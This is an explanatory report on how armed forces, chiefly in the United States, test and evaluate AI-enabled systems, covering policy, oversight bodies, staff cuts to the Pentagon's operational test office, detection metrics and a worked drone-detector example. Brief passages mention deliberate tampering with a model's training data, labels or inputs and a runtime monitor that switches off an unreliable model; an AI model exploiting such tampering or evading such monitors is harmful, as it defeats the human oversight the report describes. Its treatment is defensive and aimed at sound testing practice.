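# Testing and evaluating military AI systems, and the failures that recur

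## What does it mean to test a military AI system?

Armed forces test AI systems to decide whether to field them, on what conditions, and with what warnings for their users. This work is called test and evaluation, and it is much older than AI. The US Air Force founded its test centre in 1951, partly to reduce the aircraft accident rate, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) tests AI. The British Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, defines the term as the "disciplined collection and analysis of evidence" about how systems behave and perform, in order to understand and improve them and ensure they are safe and fit for purpose.

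Most of the public record is American. The Pentagon publishes its test policies and guidebooks, and congressional auditors report on its AI programmes. Britain and NATO have published less. Classified programmes anywhere may do things that no public document describes.

### The systems in question

Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Four kinds of system matter most here.

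Object recognition is the most familiar use of military AI. Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, picks out objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. A possible target appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen.

Autonomous vehicles are another kind. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove the human operator or leave the operator much less to do. A driverless supply truck that picks its own route across open ground is a simple example. Autonomy and AI are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as handing a task to a machine and AI as one way of getting the task done, so a truck that follows hand-written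 rules can also be autonomous.

Decision-support systems help commanders choose what to do. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, the software developed around Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a user who selects a target the AI has detected, compares the available means of striking it by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen.

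Language models, which generate text in response to written prompts, are the newest kind of military AI. An AI agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools and a memory. In June 2026 the Pentagon, also now called the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a set of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The strength of that promise depends on what testing, evaluation and oversight require anyone to do.

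### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system, which in everyday talk are often all called "testing". Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. Somebody outside the test organisation usually then decides whether to field the system, weighing that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule.

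Suppose testers run an image detector over 1,000 satellite images, 100 of which show a missile launcher. The test result is that the detector finds 80 of the launchers. If the requirement was 90, the evaluators will conclude that the detector falls short. A commander whose analysts find only 60 without help may still want it, perhaps with a warning that it misses one launcher in five, and fielding it would not be improper. A statement that the army "tested and fielded" the detector therefore does not mean that it passed.

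The result is also evidence only about the exact version and configuration of the detector that testers examined, which they call the test article. Evidence about one test article does not automatically apply to the next.

The two main forms of testing are developmental and operational, and in the United States separate offices oversee them. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. It finds faults and checks technical specifications, first for each part and then for the assembled whole. In operational testing, typical military users try the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to learn whether it works for its mission. For aircraft, the Air Force has traditionally kept the two apart. A system that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental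 testing. The National Academies committee thought this arrangement had worked well for most weapons over some 70 years but fails for AI. Developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change, so development has no clear end.

Operational testers judge a few broad qualities, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines:

- **Effectiveness** is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions against opposition. The judgement concerns the unit and not the machine alone. An accurate detector that analysts ignore does not make the unit any more effective.
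- **Suitability** is the degree to which forces can put a system into field use and keep it going. It takes in reliability, maintenance, training, safety, the human interface and the ability to work with other equipment.
- **Survivability** is the degree to which a system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. Cyberattack and electronic attack count here as well as missiles.

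Weapons are also tested for lethality. For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) extends survivability testing to several forms of adversarial corruption, meaning deliberate tampering with a model, its training data or its inputs to make it fail. As issued, the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

The think tank CNAS, which studied the Pentagon's testing of AI and autonomous systems, warned that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS, 2025). It advised program offices to keep revising their measures together with testers and operators.

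### How learned systems differ from ordinary software

Programmers write the rules of conventional software themselves, whereas in machine learning they write a procedure that derives the rules from examples. To make a launcher detector, developers collect images that people have labelled as showing a launcher or not. A training algorithm compares the model's output for each image with the label and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers test the model on images they kept out of training. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a language model may have billions.

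Some AI systems, such as expert systems, do not learn. They apply rules that people wrote, and the Department of Defense guidebook treats them as "just software". Almost all the new difficulties for testers come from machine learning.

Testing a model is difficult partly because nobody can write a complete specification of what it should do. For ordinary flight software, engineers break a general requirement down into detailed ones and check the code against each. No one can write such requirements for how a missile launcher looks, pixel by pixel, which is largely why engineers train a model instead. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), the British regulator of military flying, found that assuring AI has much in common with assuring traditional software, but that the two differ significantly in their low-level requirements and how to verify them. It warned that the resulting safety risks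 may be hard to quantify.

Without a specification, testing is easier if a system behaves smoothly, so that if it works at two neighbouring test points, it probably works in between. Aircraft mostly behave this way, and testers can use physics to predict where they won't, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook makes this comparison and notes that in most cases no such theory exists for machine learning. A tiny change in the input can sharply change the output, and these abrupt changes may be scattered throughout the range of conditions rather than confined to its edges.

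A detector also depends on the examples it was trained on, and may fail in situations they don't cover. The National Academies committee called it certain that fielded models will be used in conditions missing from their training data. Testers of AI therefore have to examine datasets as well as machines. They need to know where the images came from, what they cover, who labelled them and how well.

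Failures are also harder to diagnose than in ordinary software, where an engineer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. A wrong label from an image model results from the combined effect of millions of parameters, most of which mean nothing to a person who inspects them. Techniques for explaining a model's output sometimes help, but engineers usually add examples and retrain the model, which can change its behaviour on inputs it used to handle correctly.

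Every update to a military AI system creates a new system to test. According to the Department of Defense manual, even repeated training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may also change its behaviour. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps a memory can come to differ from the version testers examined, even without a declared update.

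Some of these are differences of degree. Large conventional programs also have more possible states than anyone can test, and engineers patch them regularly. But an engineer can read a patch to conventional code and form a fair idea of what it affects, while someone who retrains a model has to test it to find out what changed.

### Recall and precision

The detector from the earlier example found 80 of 100 launchers. That figure leaves out its false alarms. A full account needs four counts, here with invented numbers:

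| | Launcher in the image | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector raises an alert** | 80 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
| **Detector raises no alert** | 20 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) | 880 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector gets right, here 94 percent. Accuracy is nearly useless in this case because a detector that never raised an alert would score 90 percent. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a more extreme example, a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is 99.99999 percent accurate.

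Precision depends on how common the target is. If the same detector processes 10,000 images, of which 100 show a launcher, and makes errors at the same rates as before, it still finds 80 launchers but now raises 440 false alarms. Precision drops to 15 percent. Testers may well fill a test set with launchers to get enough examples, but the precision they report will then be higher than what users see in the field, where launchers are rarer.

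Developers can usually trade recall against precision by changing how readily the detector raises an alert. Some reports combine the two into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. For the detector in the table, it is 0.73. A more cautious detector that found 67 of the 100 launchers and raised 17 false alarms would also score 0.73. A commander who fears missing a launcher would prefer the first detector, while one who fears striking a civilian truck would prefer the cautious one. Which errors matter more depends on the mission, which the F1 score does not take into account.

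### Failure modes, causes and consequences

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, separate from the cause and the consequence. One failure mode would be the detector repeatedly marking long civilian trucks as launchers. The cause may be that the training images contained few such trucks, or that somebody tampered with the labels. An analyst may spot the mistake and lose only a minute, or a strike may hit the truck.

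Distinguishing a failure's mode from its cause has practical uses. Adding images of trucks would be a sensible remedy if the dataset had too few, but a poor one for sabotage, where the urgent question is who had access to the data. An analyst's careful second look may prevent the strike even if nobody finds the cause. A test that counts wrong labels will reveal the mode but not whether the cause was accidental or deliberate.

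### Claim, evidence and argument

Testers and officials need a way to draw conclusions about the system in service from results like these. An assurance case is a structured attempt to do so. British military aviation uses a version called the safety case, which covers only safety. Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into three parts. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable in its intended use. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence from the test to the claim about the system in the field.

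For the launcher detector, the claim might be that trained analysts who use it will find at least 70 percent of launchers in satellite images of a certain region. The evidence is the table of counts. The argument must include reasons to think that the fielded version matches the test article, that the test conditions resemble those in the region, that the 1,000 images fairly represent the ones to come, and that the count measures what matters for the mission. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the claim is about analysts using the detector and the count covers only the detector.

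There is no basis for confidence in a claim without evidence, and evidence collected without a claim may satisfy a procedure but doesn't help anyone decide. Richard and colleagues worry most about a file that has a clear claim and plenty of evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because it looks complete. If all 1,000 images were taken in summer, every number in the table can be correct and still give little reason to trust the detector in January.

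## Who does the testing, and how independent are they?

If the US Army decides to buy the launcher detector, half a dozen organisations may produce or judge the evidence about it, and most of them have a stake in the result.

### One programme and its testers

The company that built the detector tests it first. This vendor holds the training data and the earliest results, and it wants the sale. Next comes the Army's programme office, which manages the purchase. It may run its own developmental tests or only review the contractor's data, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, a December 2025 review of the Pentagon's test policies. If it only reviews the data, the government has checked the vendor's calculations but has not tested the detector itself. The office has strong leverage while it negotiates the contract, when it can demand access to the training data or a fresh test of every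 new version. Once it signs, these cost extra, if the vendor will sell them at all.

The Pentagon's developmental test office, which belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, sets policy for this early testing and monitors whether it is adequate. It relies more on test plans and written advice than on tests of its own. It also produced the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems. The office's director urges developers to examine early how people work with a system, to avoid "costly rework".

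Then the Army Test and Evaluation Command runs an operational test, in which soldiers use the detector. The Navy and the Air Force have equivalent agencies. These agencies are separate from the programme office, so the people who run the test are not also responsible for the detector's budget and schedule. But they are not independent of the customer, because they belong to the service that asked for the detector.

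The operational test office is outside the military services. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed in tests. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office's staff approve the operational test plans of major programmes, follow the tests and write a separate assessment, which may contradict the service's own. By law, a major programme cannot go into full production until Congress has received the director's report. The secretary can still go ahead after a damning report, but legislators will know what the testers found.

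The Chief Digital and AI Office's job is to spread AI through the department. Under the Department of War's AI strategy (January 2026), it can demand data from any component, and a component that refuses has seven days to justify itself. It also measures how quickly projects deploy and writes benchmarks for the "objectivity" of the models the Pentagon buys. The strategy does not give it the power to hold back a system that hasn't been tested enough.

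How many of these bodies review the detector depends on how the Army buys it. By law, the operational test office must approve a test plan for major defense acquisition programmes, the most expensive kind. The Pentagon's faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, falls outside the office's formal mandate, though the office can choose to oversee programmes on it. As of February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, warned GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Because a detector costs far less than a bomber, the Army could easily field it without any outside evaluation.

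### What the binding rules demand

The Pentagon has published a lot of advice on testing AI, but much of it is not binding. GAO's auditors left guidance out of their December review because programmes can generally choose whether to follow it, whereas policies require action. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, similarly distinguish instructions and manuals, which set out what a programme must do, from guidebooks, which explain how it might do it.

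The best-known binding rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing of both kinds, and retesting after a system changes. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for certain defensive systems.

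Every weapon must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the circumstances. That may be sensible policy, but it is awkward for testers because the phrase sets no threshold that a system could pass or fail.

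A system's category can also change without any change to the machine. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so the drone counts in practice as semi-autonomous. If a commander dropped that rule, the same software would become an autonomous weapon under the directive. Tests in which an operator approved every strike would offer little evidence about how it behaves without that approval.

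The directive probably doesn't cover the launcher detector, which draws boxes on a screen but doesn't fire a weapon. AI agents that plan operations are harder to classify, and Just Security argues that the Pentagon should settle the question. Manual 5000.101, issued by the operational test office in 2024, fills part of the gap. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and it applies to AI that is not itself a weapon. But the manual excludes generative AI, so the Pentagon's newest agents are subject only to general rules that weren't written for language models.

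Both documents may change soon, if they have not already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires the secretary to update 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in July. The deadline passed in early September without any prominent report of a new text, so the 2023 version is still the one to cite, with some caution. It is unclear whether the department revised the AI manual in 2026, though the memorandum requires agencies to bring all related policies into line once the new guidance is out.

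Some changes have loosened the rules, but the department has also issued a new manual on developmental testing against cyberattack that applies to all its systems, as Jamison (2026) reported in March in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*. Congress may add requirements of its own, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July.

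### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding good systems quickly. Hegseth allowed the office 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within seven days, put its senior civilian leaders on leave and promised savings of more than $300 million a year. The memorandum does not list the redundant functions or show how he calculated the savings.

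Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they count different things. The office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so the order halved it to 45 people. GAO instead counted authorised civilian posts. There were 126 of these, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The order left 30. The number of civilian posts later rose to 45, which is easy to confuse with the original limit of 45 for civilians and military staff combined.

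GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the June 2026 audit of the reorganisation, breaks the civilian posts down by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
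| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The May column adds up to 89, not 126, perhaps because it omits units that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times reported that one of those units had handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, so it seems the likely one to have dealt with questions about AI. Cyber staffing has nearly recovered, which should help with testing AI systems against some attacks. Land warfare, which would presumably test the Army's launcher detector, has about a quarter of its former posts.

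Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps they named. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the contractor that managed the data. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after years of staying between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. GAO does not say how many removals the staff cuts caused, a question Warren and Norcross put to Hegseth in their August letter.

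The loss of rank may matter as much as the loss of staff. The deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, whose members rank roughly with two-star generals. GAO said this put them "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. The office replaced them with action officers who took on the deputy role as a second job. An official who has to tell a general that his test plan is inadequate is now likely to be several grades below him.

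Much of this evidence comes from interviews with the office's own staff, who have an obvious interest in a larger office, but the data outage and the shorter list do not depend on their opinions. GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the smaller office had missed. That is only mildly reassuring, because a fault that testers miss goes unrecorded and may not appear until the weapon is used in a war.

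In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, a former senior defense official gave the best argument against alarm over the cut. The services run the tests and write the first evaluations, so a smaller oversight office was unlikely to make equipment less safe. The official said a change in testing standards would be more serious, and the order did not seem to involve one. This was a fair reading in May 2025, but it relied on the standards and the services' testers staying as they were. In November, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, and the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office refers to the services cutting their own test capabilities as well.

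The office's work has also become harder for outsiders to follow. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which included its figures on how often tests were adequate. The Pentagon said the removal would "strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group that has archived copies. The security benefit is hard to see, because the reports were unclassified and the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses. According to POGO, the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report. Members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Congress had already asked for an account of how the reorganisation affected testing,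 due within 60 days of its 2026 spending law, but the office had not delivered it by May.

### Waivers and the 30-day target

The January 2026 strategy applies the same thinking to AI. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

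Congress gave the operational test office its power to approve test plans for major programmes, so the board cannot waive that approval. Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are department policy, and nothing in the wording of the board's powers exempts them from a waiver. The strategy does not mention either document, and there is no public record of the board waiving a test. The AI systems most exposed to a waiver are therefore the smaller and faster projects, which are also the least likely to be on the operational test office's list.

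Hegseth also wants vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a "primary procurement criterion". Within those 30 days, somebody would have to obtain and secure each new model, test it on military tasks, test it again inside the surrounding software, and let users try it under realistic conditions. Testers could do some of this with automated suites prepared in advance, and those may be enough for a tool that drafts routine emails. For an agent that proposes targets, a month would leave very little time for realistic trials with users.

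NSPM-11, the June memorandum, pushes for speed as the strategy does, but it includes more that would help testers. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for this work. A roadmap for computing resources is to include an AI test range, if there is money for it. The White House also wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would keep vendors from making test results obsolete by updating a model after the test without telling anyone.

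The memorandum never mentions the operational test office. It gives the job of standardising AI tests to intelligence and security officials, who know a lot about attacks on computer systems but may know less about whether infantry officers can use those systems when tired. The officials can publish their test methods "where appropriate", so the public may not see them.

### The case for speed and the case for independent testing

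Hegseth argued for speed in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He means that delay is dangerous too, because soldiers who wait ten years for a perfect detector spend those years without one. In the January strategy, he writes of AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports him as saying that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

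On the other side, Warren and Norcross write that the operational test office's public reports exist so that "critical deficiencies are fixed so service members are not harmed or killed". Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the 2025 cuts "reckless and damaging" and warned that they would expose troops and taxpayers to untested systems.

Hegseth is right that waiting does harm, and the Pentagon is very slow. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in a similar count in 2019. But his trade-off makes sense only if the new system lowers operational risk. If analysts find 60 of 100 launchers without help, a detector that finds 80 is worth having early, but one that finds 40 is worse than nothing if analysts rely on it and stop looking. Someone besides the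 company that sold the detector has to measure which kind the Army has bought.

Testing is also unlikely to cause most of the delay. Programmes often blame problems found in tests, but GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". Officials start with optimistic assumptions about cost and performance that tests show to be wrong late in the programme, and skipping the tests would not remove the faults.

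GAO proposes testing earlier and more often. It compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, use digital models of the product and keep asking users what they think. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of this, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, contained very little. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had acted on none of them by August 2026.

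Parts of the January strategy look similar to GAO's advice. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", with prototypes in operators' hands and feedback within days. This suits AI because developers keep retraining it. It will catch faults that annoy users, but it is a poor way to catch faults they cannot see. Analysts can complain about false alarms, but not about launchers that both they and the detector missed. Counting those requires a test in which someone else knows the right answers. The strategy's measures, chiefly speed, usage and "mission impact", do not require such a test, and a detector can score well on the first two while missing half its targets.

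### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. This binding directive covers AI across defence, while the American rules divide the subject between weapons and operational tests. It makes designated senior officers in the main parts of the ministry answerable for the responsible use of AI in their areas. It is unclear whether the ministry has revised it since.

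An AI system that flies must also satisfy the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates safety and is independent of the project team. This check is useful but narrower than the American operational test office's, since a detector can be safe to fly but bad at finding launchers. QinetiQ, a private company, runs many of the ministry's test ranges under a long-term agreement. Britain has no test office with a legal duty to report to the legislature every year, so outsiders can read what British policy requires of AI projects but learn very little about how any particular system performed.

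NATO mostly relies on its members to test their own weapons. Allies agreed on principles for responsible use of AI in 2021 and later set up a review board to help put them into practice. In its revised 2024 AI strategy, the alliance promised a shared AI testing network that would draw on members' existing test centres. NATO also buys some systems itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of Maven Smart System for its military headquarters and advertised that the purchase had taken only six months from stating the requirement. It did not publish test results alongside the announcement.

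Australia has described its approach in more detail than most countries. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, its government set out a "system of control" that runs from design through testing, legal review and training to the use of a weapon in combat. Australia, like Britain, must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. Legal reviewers need good test evidence to judge what a weapon will probably do when soldiers use it. The government explained in the paper where testing fits in, but it did not give results for any AI system or say who could stop one that had failed.

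## How is an AI system tested, from the model to the field?

Suppose an army wants software that finds military vehicles in video from a small reconnaissance drone. The model draws a box around each vehicle it detects, and a soldier on the ground looks at the box and decides whether to report the vehicle to headquarters. The army has to learn whether the model can find vehicles, whether it still can when it runs on the drone's own computer, whether soldiers work better with it, and whether it helps in battle.

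The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) publishes separate testing frameworks for the model, the integrated system, its human users, and operations. These four categories overlap and do not set a fixed schedule. After some preparation, a test team usually works through them in roughly that order, and it returns to the earlier ones whenever engineers retrain the model.

### Stating the intended use

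The army first writes down where and how soldiers will use the detector. In this invented case, they will use it to look for tanks, armoured carriers and military trucks in daytime colour video from one type of drone, flying 300 to 1,000 metres above farmland. They will not use it at night or in snow, or to choose targets without a soldier's review.

In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense recommends that testers check three things at this early stage: whether enough suitable data exist, whether the platform can supply the computing power, electricity and cooling the model will need, and whether people can do the job the plan gives them. The department blames inadequate feasibility checks for some of its costliest failed purchases. If the drone's battery cannot power the processor, a later test would reveal the problem, but only after the army had paid for the model.

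The statement of use is good enough if two testers who read it would agree on whether a given flight falls within it. Later tests can't resolve disputes caused by vague limits. For example, unless the statement explicitly excludes snow, the vendor and the army can argue about whether a failure in snow counts.

### Turning the use into requirements

A requirement such as "finds vehicles reliably" is too vague to measure, and a poorly chosen measure can make the system worse. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-attack alarm whose maker is rewarded only for detecting attacks. The maker then trains the system with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, false alarms multiply, and troops may get an alarm that meets its specification but is useless on a mission.

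Recall on video can also mislead, because testers can count either frames or vehicles. Suppose nine trucks stay in view for 100 seconds each and ten others for 10 seconds each. A model that detects the first nine the whole time and never detects the other ten is right for 900 of 1,000 truck-seconds, so its recall per frame is 90 percent. But it has found only 9 of the 19 trucks, or 47 percent, and a soldier would probably miss the other ten too.

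The army in the example settles on these requirements:

| Need | Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Find vehicles | Share of vehicles boxed for at least one second while in view | 85 percent overall, and 70 percent in every listed condition |
| Avoid false alarms | Boxes without a military vehicle, per hour of flight | No more than 6 |
| Alert in time | Delay between a vehicle coming into view and a box on the soldier's screen | Under 3 seconds for 95 percent of the vehicles found |
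| Locate vehicles | Distance between the map marker and the vehicle | Under 20 metres for 90 percent of the vehicles found |
| Help the crew | Vehicles correctly reported, compared with crews who lack the detector | At least 20 percent more, with no more false reports |

The first row has two thresholds because a model can have a good average and still hardly work in one condition. Developers can choose the thresholds by training several trial versions with different penalties for misses and false alarms, then plotting the trade-off between the two. Commanders then pick the point on the curve that suits the mission.

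A requirement is ready when it traces back to a mission need and testers can measure it. If the army sets the wrong requirement, tests of the model will not expose the error, because testers will be comparing the model with the wrong number. The error may appear only in a field exercise, perhaps years later.

### Building the test data

Developers need one set of footage to train the model, a second to compare versions as they adjust it, and a third for the final test. If they hold the third set themselves, they can fit the model to it, either deliberately or by trying versions until one scores well.

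Testers prevent this with sequestered data, which are test data withheld from the developer. A government team films and labels its own footage, keeps it on its own computers and runs the finished model there. It gives the vendor overall scores but not the clips that the model got wrong, because engineers could use those clips to raise the score without improving the model. Each score still reveals a little about the test data, so a team that tests many versions has to keep adding new footage.

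The team should also split footage by flight, not by frame. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if some go into training and others into the test, the model can score well by memorising scenes. Two flights over the same village on the same afternoon cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

Testers must judge how different the test footage should be from the training footage. The Department of Defense notes that if the two are closely alike, the result will not apply to new conditions, and if they differ too much, the model will fail without testers learning much. Researchers are still working on ways to measure the similarity. Few measures exist of how well a dataset matches the expected battlefield, so testers have to rely on experts. Testers may also struggle to get access to the training data, because standard contract language on "data" may not cover it, just as standard language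 on "software" may not cover the model.

Testers then check the data in two ways. Verification asks whether the footage is sound: correctly labelled, sufficient, and free from tampering. Validation asks whether it suits the mission. Footage in which every tank belongs to the army's own forces could pass the first check and fail the second. In the example, two people label each clip independently and must agree on 98 percent of the vehicles, no flight may appear in both the training and the test footage, and the set must cover every listed combination of height, terrain and vehicle type. (How many examples of each it needs is a statistical question.)

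These checks are the best chance to find a gap that the training and test footage share. A model trained on unrepresentative video will probably work badly in the field, but it can score very well in testing if the test video is unrepresentative in the same way.

### Testing the model alone

Testers run the model on the sequestered footage and count the vehicles it finds and the boxes it draws where there is no vehicle, overall and for each condition. Since this takes only computers, they can process far more video than the army could film for a single exercise.

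Testers of conventional weapons save effort with a method called design of experiments. They test a limited number of combinations of conditions, such as height, light and vehicle type, and estimate the results in between. The Department of Defense warns that this method tends to make learned systems look more predictable than they are, because their behaviour may change abruptly between the tested points. It also recommends automated searches for failures. A search program might take a clip in which the model finds a truck, make small changes to the brightness, angle or background, keep the change that weakens the detection most, and repeat until the model misses the truck. Such a search doesn't measure how often the model fails, but it can find failures that a planned grid of tests would miss.

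Metamorphic testing checks how a model's outputs change when testers alter its inputs in a known way, and often needs no labels. If testers mirror a clip from left to right, the model's boxes should move to the mirrored positions. If one disappears, the model has made a mistake in at least one of the two versions, whatever the clip contains. For some models, engineers can also use mathematical techniques called formal methods to calculate a limit on the worst error.

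In the example, the model passes if it meets the first two requirements in the table and the searches have found no serious failure that soldiers are likely to encounter. A miss that occurs only in very rare lighting conditions may be tolerable. Testers can also be most confident at this step that a fault lies in the model, because once the model is on the drone, the camera or the radio may equally have caused a missed truck.

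### Testing the whole system

Engineers now connect the model to the drone's camera, computer, navigation unit and radio, and to the soldier's screen. The CDAO framework for this stage covers functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the advice is to add parts gradually and test after each addition. A team that connects everything at once will have trouble working out which connection caused a failure.

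Many faults at this stage involve parts that work well on their own. The radio may compress the video so much that small trucks blend into the field behind them. The processor may slow down when it gets hot, so that boxes arrive late. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second and the software matches each image with a position reading that is half a second old, the box on the screen will be correct but the marker on the map will be off by ten metres, half the permitted error. No test on recorded video would have shown these faults. The whole system, from camera to screen, passes if it meets the requirements for detection, delay and location.

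Some designs include runtime assurance, in which a monitor continuously checks whether the model is reliable enough to use. On the drone, the monitor could compare the incoming video with the conditions in the training footage. If the drone flew into fog, the monitor would switch off the boxes and prompt the soldier to search by eye. This can make a brittle model safer to use, but testers must also check that the monitor detects fog in time, that it turns the boxes off and back on correctly, and that the soldier, who may have relied on the boxes for the past hour, can take over.

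### Testing with operators

The next test compares how ordinary drone crews perform with and without the boxes. The crews search half of a set of flights in each condition, and the testers vary the order so that practice does not favour either one. They record which vehicles each crew reports, how long the search takes and how hard the crew has to work. In the example, the detector passes if crews correctly report at least 20 percent more vehicles with it and make no more false reports than without it.

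According to the Department of Defense, the CDAO framework calls for representative users, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". The framework covers 13 aspects of how people use a system, including workload, trust and awareness of the system's limits. Testers can check awareness of limits by pausing a flight and asking the soldier whether the detector will cope with the woodland ahead. A soldier who expects it to work where it fails is a hazard, even if the day's score was good. Surveys alone measure these aspects poorly, so testers also need to watch what people do.

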